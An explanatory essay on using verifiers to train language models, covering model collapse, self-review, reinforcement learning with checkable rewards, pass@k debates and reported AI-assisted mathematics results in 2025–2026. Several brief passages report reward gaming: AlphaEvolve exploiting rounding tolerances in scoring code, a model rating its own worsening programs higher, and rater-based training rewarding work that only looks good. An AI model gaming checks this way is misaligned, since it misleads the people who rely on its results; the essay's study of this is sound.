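In the chains of models that declined, each model learned from the previous one's unchecked output. Developers can instead check generated answers and train only on the ones that pass. Researchers call this check a verifier. It can be a program that compares an answer with a known solution, a set of tests for code, a proof checker or a person.

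Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers it accepts 270 right ones and 70 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. If *r* is the share of right answers, *φ* the chance of accepting a right one and *ψ* the chance of accepting a wrong one, the share after checking is

$$\frac{r\varphi}{r\varphi+(1-r)\psi}$$

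If a checker accepts answers at random, *φ* equals *ψ* and the share stays at 30%. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the checker's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In this example, each decision carries about 0.46 bits of information about whether an answer is right, compared with none for a random decision.

A second round of generating, checking and training helps only if the checker's mistakes differ from those it made in the first. If the next model is right 79% of the time and the checker's errors are random, 97% of the answers it accepts will be right. But a test suite with no test for an empty list will accept the same faulty program every time. If all the checker's mistakes are repeated like this, the share of accepted answers that are right will stay at 79%, however many rounds are run.

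### How good a checker has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard algebra problem with a known solution. When the network gave one answer per matrix, 20.2% of the answers were within 1% of the truth. When it kept 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the network could not reliably pick out the accurate candidates, and the one it gave the highest probability was accurate for only 19.2% of the matrices.

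The researchers also proved how many errors a checker can cope with in a simple case, where every question has two possible answers and the amount of generated data is unlimited. If a share *p* of the generated answers is wrong, a new model learns the truth as long as right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking. This holds when *p* is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a new model could learn perfectly as long as fewer than 90% of the generated answers were wrong. Without a checker, the limit is 50%, and above it the model would learn the opposite of the truth. If 70% of the generated answers were wrong, about a fifth of those the checker accepted would also be wrong. The new model could still be perfect because it always gives the more common answer, as a language model does at a temperature near zero.

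In the eigenvalue task, new networks trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the network that had generated them, which had learned from only 200,000 correct examples. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. Even a very poor checker, which kept every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, was enough to beat the generator. Wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so the correct answers do not have to outnumber all the wrong ones combined. Under the two-answer theory, a better checker would be needed, since about 80% of the generator's answers were wrong.

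Choosing a checker was harder for news summaries. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. However, the test also counted shared words, and the checker could only select summaries by comparing them with the professional ones, which makes the result less surprising.

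Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select summaries worked no better than selecting them at random. Llama-2 did better by choosing the summaries that were most predictable to it. Feng and colleagues think this favoured articles that were easy to learn from. The articles were also new to Llama-2, so people had still supplied material it lacked.

A checker could also reduce the need for the ever larger samples that Xu and colleagues had proposed to keep a chain of models accurate. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on samples labelled good or bad, and report that it prevented collapse in simple statistical models with samples of constant size. However, their proof assumes that the random error shrinks from round to round, which normally requires samples that grow at least slowly.

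### Models that review their own code

A model that checks its own work has no outside source of information. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested this with four models that write computer programs. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a reviewing rule selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those. Some rules were external, such as accepting any program that compiles (that is, the computer can read it as valid code). In self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter.

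The table gives the share of problems that each model solved in one attempt on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with tests. For each model, it shows the external rule and the form of self-review that did best.

| Model | At the start | No review | External rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
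| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every rule. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, but self-review gave better results for three of the four models. On a second set of problems, MBPP+, three of the four self-reviewed models did worse than the unreviewed ones. Self-review also chose its 5,000 programs from a larger pool of 20,000, while the compiling rule took the first 5,000 that passed.

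The external rules were weak because they did not test whether a program was correct. For example, a program that always returns zero will compile. For the Qwen model, requiring programs to compile raised the share of accepted programs that passed an execution check from 33% to 90%, but the model's score still fell by almost three quarters. Adding 5% of fresh, verified programs did not help either. Some of the decline may come from training repeatedly on a few thousand examples, which also harmed the model that learned only from human biographies.

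The experiment gives better evidence of how self-review fails. In the clearest case, a model gave its own programs higher and higher scores as they got worse. Song and colleagues prove that reviewing has no effect if the reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, which is the case of a checker with *φ* equal to *ψ*.

### From Go to mathematics

Go has a perfect verifier because its rules determine who has won. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only from its own games. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human moves than a network trained to imitate them, but it played much better.

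Playing against itself also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Every game had a winner, so there was always a success to learn from, whereas a beginner trying to prove a hard theorem may fail every time.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models. In a popular method called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and each earns a reward *r* of 1 for a right final answer or 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

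$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σᵣ* is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The model then writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

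The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it worked solutions. It reported that the model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, as one might expect when the reward depends only on the answer and its format. The base model had already learned a great deal of mathematics from human text, so R1-Zero did not start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did.

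### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that human data limits what AI systems can learn, because existing text cannot contain theorems and technologies beyond what people understand. A system trained to reason from the writing of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the writing of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to do the same by acting, observing the results and learning from rewards based on those results.

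This argument fits the experiments on pure imitation, in which no model learned to do anything beyond the combined abilities of the group it imitated. Training that rewards correct answers can reward an answer that nobody in the group could have given.

The argument shows that learning from results has no built-in limit at human level, but not how far a particular method will get. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so a model that began with random text would practically never write a correct proof. It needs to train on human text first, and that text may also determine which ideas it tries.

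### Whether the training adds abilities

To find out what reinforcement learning adds, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 90%, the model has become much more reliable on a problem it could already solve before training.

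In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was right far more often per attempt, but it could solve fewer problems. For example, training might raise the success rate from 10% to 90% on one problem and lower it from 1% to zero on another. The average success rate for a single attempt would then rise from 5.5% to 45%, while the average chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts would fall from 96% to 50%.

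Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but failed four that the base model had solved. Even with its temperature raised until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved above the base model's at every number of attempts.

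Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. Every answer in AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. For the hardest problems the base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution in five of six clear cases. One of the solutions they print as correct gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later uses 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancel out. The method is right, but a strict examiner would not call the solution correct. Guessing is a much smaller problem in programming, where an answer has to pass many tests.

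The main reply came from a team at the chip company NVIDIA in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code, and reported that it solved problems its base model never did. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. Four of the *ProRL* researchers also worked on a more sceptical paper, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that the problems models could no longer solve after this kind of training generally outnumbered those they could newly solve.

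Some of the difference may depend on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on problems from other fields could also raise scores in mathematics. This suggests that the mathematics must have been in the base model already, and the paper concludes that such gains "largely exploit the base model". Web text contains a lot of school mathematics but few examples of an unusual puzzle, so training has more to add for the puzzle.

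A language model gives every token some probability, so in that sense every possible proof is "already in" the base model. The number of attempts needed to find a solution matters more. If a solution has a one in a trillion chance, nobody will find it by sampling, and training that makes it reliable has added an ability for any practical purpose.

Both sides compare a model with its own base model, not with people. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about every model, such models could still do better than people or find something new. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance, on each attempt, of writing a proof that no mathematician has found. A proof checker could pick it out of a few hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning could train the model to write such proofs often.

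The narrowing is still a drawback, because rare but correct approaches disappear while common ones become more common, much as rare words disappeared in the chains of models without a checker. A program that checks only the final answer cannot prevent this, because it gives the hundredth copy of a familiar solution the same reward as a new one.

### Problems that no attempt solves

If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are zero and no attempt scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, which a model would have to solve to gain new abilities. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 contains a success only 15% of the time.

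Training on easier problems first can teach a model to solve a harder problem that it would almost never have been rewarded for at the start. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so it has about a 0.3% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. But it solves a two-step problem of the same kind 1% of the time, which is enough for training to begin. If practice on two-step problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time.

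Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the factories, so a model could not have seen solutions in its training text. In one family of puzzles, a factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles despite 128 attempts at each.

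Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed, until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and then returned to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly. The trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

Practice on some easier families of puzzles could replace the partial credit. Matching repeated patterns worked, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as digits of a number did not. In a harder family, the model solved no puzzles even with partial credit.

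This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model something it could not do before in any practical number of attempts. Failing 12,800 times does not prove that its chance was zero, since an average chance of 0.02% per attempt would be consistent with this. But the change from almost never to almost always is far larger than any in the table from Yue and colleagues. However, the skill was new only to the model, because the researchers had designed the puzzles and knew how to solve them.

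Sun and colleagues also tested how far such skills carry over. They trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with one complication at a time, such as a moving box or gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, which it had almost never solved before. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting positions from which a ball repeats the same path for ever.

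Cai and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher. They gave each model being trained 256 attempts per problem to find the problems it could barely solve or not solve at all. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, trained the model on the teacher's solutions and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas it fell by half a point with ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied very few solutions, but the result does not show what rewards could do without them, and Yue and colleagues had already raised pass@k through distillation.

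All these models are far smaller than the leading chat systems and were trained for much less time. Experiments on them show that reinforcement learning can have either effect, depending on the problems and the rewards, but not which effect is more common in the largest systems.

### Where nothing can check the answer

Checking works best where a wrong answer almost never passes. This matters more as problems get harder, because right answers become rarer. If only 1% of a model's answers are right, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones produces a set of accepted answers of which only 8% are right. With a checker that accepts 99% of right answers and one wrong answer in 10,000, 99% of the accepted answers are right. A proof checker or a thorough set of tests can come close to this second level of accuracy. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to judge whether a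 novel is good, whether a historian's interpretation is correct or whether a pension reform will work.

Developers often use another language model as the judge in such cases. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to propose research ideas that follow on from a published paper. Three language models judged the proposals. Their approval may be a reasonable guide to what reviewers would like, but only an experiment could show whether an idea works. The news experiment showed that a better writer is not always a better judge, and judges that learned from much the same text as the proposer may share its mistakes.

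People can also judge answers, and their judgments add outside information. A model trained on their ratings may come to write better than they do, but the training does not reward improvements they cannot recognise, and it can reward work that only looks good to them. Silver and Sutton therefore prefer ratings from people who have experienced the result, such as those who have eaten a cake rather than only read its recipe.

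In these fields, the claim that models cannot be more skilled than people is harder to refute, because no reward pushes a model past what its raters can recognise. Models may well produce something new, such as a correct new interpretation of a poem or a new cause of a disease, but they will also produce many new ideas that are wrong, and someone has to find out which are correct. Testing one idea in a drug trial can take years, whereas Sun and colleagues checked 768 programs at every training step.

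## New mathematics and science from language models, since 2025

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model can produce something valuable that no person has, because there is no known answer for the model to copy and a program can often check a proposed answer.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. People give it a problem, a starting program and a second program that scores solutions. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

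The most famous improvement is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Programmers can divide larger matrices into blocks and apply the method repeatedly, so the number of multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n*^2.792, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's method.

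Anyone can check the method by multiplying it out. Whether it was new depends on how the problem is stated. Abraham Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970, but it assumes that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*, which holds for numbers but not for blocks. Among methods that work on blocks, 48 multiplications was a record. The new method therefore meets the strictest measure of newness, which requires an output to be new to everyone and worth having, though it saves only one multiplication in 49.

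### Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on his website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Head Topics' *OpenAI Model Challenges 80-Year Math Assumption in Erdős Problem* cites this episode as a reason for caution about later claims.

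Those ten solutions were not new. Finding a forgotten paper that solves a listed problem is useful, but Yiu and colleagues would expect that of a cultural technology such as a library.

OpenAI's next prominent Erdős result, in May 2026, was different. The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A well-chosen grid gives about

$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

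pairs, where *c* is a constant. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. According to Head Topics, OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with far more pairs than any known grid. The largest possible number is still unknown.

Most experts had believed grids were the best arrangement, so the model could not have reached its answer by repeating the common view in its training text. Head Topics cautioned that humans still needed to check the proof thoroughly. By November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treated the conjecture as resolved and described it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had settled.

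A fixed list of problems can show how often models fail, which announced successes cannot. In September 2026, Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests included a list of 68 open Erdős problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a fixed budget, and the reported total across all attempts was five. These results show that a model can solve an open problem, but the model failed on at least nine in ten of the problems on this list.

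### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the fluid has a density of 1, velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity *ν*, the outside force *f* acting on it is

$$f=\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p-\nu\,\Delta u$$

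One could invent a motion whose speed becomes infinite and use this equation to calculate the force it needs, but that force would normally become infinite or jagged too. One official version of the problem is whether a fluid can break down in this way while the force stays smooth. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The terms on the right of the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth.

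About 10,000 agents, each a copy of an unreleased model, worked on the problem at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's researchers assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and moved agents over from other problems when Navier–Stokes looked promising. The researchers also passed useful ideas between groups, including to the group that succeeded. The agents took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

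The approach came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built fluid motions from infinitely many layers that together produced a breakdown, though none did so alone. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not solve the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine, making the combined force smooth is the step that the AI groups appear to have supplied.

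In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that anyone looked at specific user data for this purpose, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of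 its products helped improve its models.

The answer matters for credit, but the theorem is new either way. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. They had also used models extensively, so their drafts were not purely human text.

### Hundreds of results at once

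On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company had given a model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers a different problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the model's failed attempts too, which would let others see what kinds of problem it cannot solve.

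OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This low rate counts only the errors readers had found by then, and OpenAI later corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

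The human contribution is harder to judge here than for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against expert opinion, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. If so, the model did part of the work that people did in the other cases. OpenAI did not answer a question about this from *Scientific American*.

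Some of the results would clearly count as new by the strictest measure, including progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich as writing that a person who had done this would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. For the obscure problems, it is safer to wait before calling the solutions new, because the mistake of October 2025 is easiest to make where few people know the literature.

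### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that every zero is either a negative even number or a complex number with real part ½. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper.

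The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement, so they first checked that the theorem stated the hypothesis correctly. Experts had already written and vetted a statement for Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. A serious mistake could remain only if all of them had missed the same flaw.

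Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it supplied. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

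A person may also have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years, released an unfinished 900-page proof on the same day, and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible, with no major gaps. Conrad describes Masullo's approach as completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, so their proof would still be new even if Masullo's holds up.

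### Old methods and new results

Those who claim that models cannot produce anything new can reply that people had supplied the methods, which is largely true of the three best-known results. The third is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Millennium Problem. A committee of five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof in November, after checking that its Lean version matched the problem.

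| Result | Earlier human work | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layered motions | Layers that add up to a smooth force |
| Yang–Mills existence | Tadeusz Balaban's techniques from the 1980s | Completion of a very complicated programme |
| Riemann hypothesis | Stepanov's 1969 proof | A replacement for calculus on whole numbers |

The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he says that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, the model mainly supplied labour. Witten expects the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, to take much longer.

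The Riemann hypothesis is harder to describe as unfinished work, because Stepanov's proof dates from 1969 and nobody had managed to extend it to whole numbers. In March 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Understanding AI reports that the new proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

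Someone who replies that a model can only recombine human methods, but grants that the recombination proves the Riemann hypothesis, has also given up the original claim, because they accept that a model can help produce something valuable that no person had produced. They are left with the narrower claim that models cannot invent methods. A fair test of that claim would apply the same standard to people, and Martínez-Zoroa's and Stepanov's methods also built on earlier ones.

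Another reply is that none of these systems only imitates. AlphaEvolve searches with a scoring program, and OpenAI's agents could run code, read the web and exchange millions of messages. The leading models have also been trained with rewards. This reply is a good defense of the claim that pure imitators are limited, since nobody has shown that a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 could produce any of these results, but it doesn't support the same claim about the systems people use.

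### What the checker contributed

Perhaps the checker did the real work, by picking a correct answer out of a mass of rubbish. Suppose a model writes *N* complete proofs and a checker picks out one that is correct. The choice supplies at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information. With a million proofs, that is about 20 bits. To single out one text of 1,000 tokens from all those possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 16,600 bits. The model must therefore already have made the correct proof enormously more likely than a random text.

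Much of that information is only grammar and notation, which any good model has, so the figure does not measure originality. A checker also contributes more if a model uses it at every step. Lean can report an error on each line of a draft, and AlphaEvolve gets a score for every program it tries. DeepMind's own tests provide more direct evidence that the quality of the proposals mattered, because AlphaEvolve did worse with the same scoring program when it used only a smaller language model.

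A scoring program can also reward bad solutions. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported that it was very good at finding loopholes in the scoring code, such as tolerances for rounding errors. Such loopholes are far less likely in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small, strictly logical program called the kernel checks the proofs, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

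### Research outside pure mathematics

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the findings already described the enzymes, Claude may have helped to analyse a discovery that people had made. If they contained only raw observations, Claude may have contributed the main idea. A search of the literature cannot show which happened, because the group could have given Claude findings it had not published. A dated record of what the researchers typed and what Claude returned could show this.

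The enzyme system may therefore be new to published science but already known to some people. The dispute over Buckmaster's drafts raises the same problem, which will become more common as scientists put unpublished work into chatbots.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of published answers by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The agents' work could count as new in the weak sense that it was not in their training text, but it did not meet the standard of being worth having. Two projects are very few, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. However,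 these researchers knew the questions best, and nothing like Lean existed to check the results independently.

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write a research proposal each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Another group of 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing which ones the model had written. On average, they rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. But of 4,000 ideas the model generated on one topic, only about 200 were distinct.

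In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from the model and some from people. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. A proposal can apparently sound original because it leaves out the practical difficulties that would have led an experienced researcher to drop it.

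Reviewers may also fail to recognise an old idea. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look specifically for plagiarism in 50 research documents that models had written. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Ratings of novelty are therefore much weaker evidence than the mathematical results, where the problem was known to be open and a program checked the answer.

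### Art, concepts and values

The argument that a model trained on human text cannot produce anything new and valuable applies to every subject. If it fails in mathematics, it cannot be used unchanged to show that a model will never write a great novel. But the proofs are not evidence that a model can write one. A mathematician can state in advance what would count as success, whereas readers often decide what is good about a new kind of novel only after someone has written it, and they disagree. The evidence from writing is less encouraging, since models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river.

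Concepts are a harder case, even within mathematics. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report in which Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. She argues that the purpose of mathematics has always been to build and understand such structures as well as to prove results. In the same report, number theorist Dongryul Kim welcomes a proof from OpenAI's October release that simplifies his own work, but doubts whether anyone understands it. Lean can certify a proof without showing which of its millions of lines contain an idea. Mathematicians could find out by isolating the main steps of the Riemann proof and trying them on other problems. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that in December no journal had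 published a full account that people could read.

Part of the work on values resembles mathematics. A hospital may want to give donated kidneys both to the sickest patients and to those who would gain the most years of life. A model could show that these rules conflict in cases nobody had considered, and a person could check its reasoning. A model may also propose a principle that no philosopher has suggested for deciding which rule should give way, but no proof checker can accept or reject the principle, and training on people's ratings will favour principles that the raters already find acceptable.
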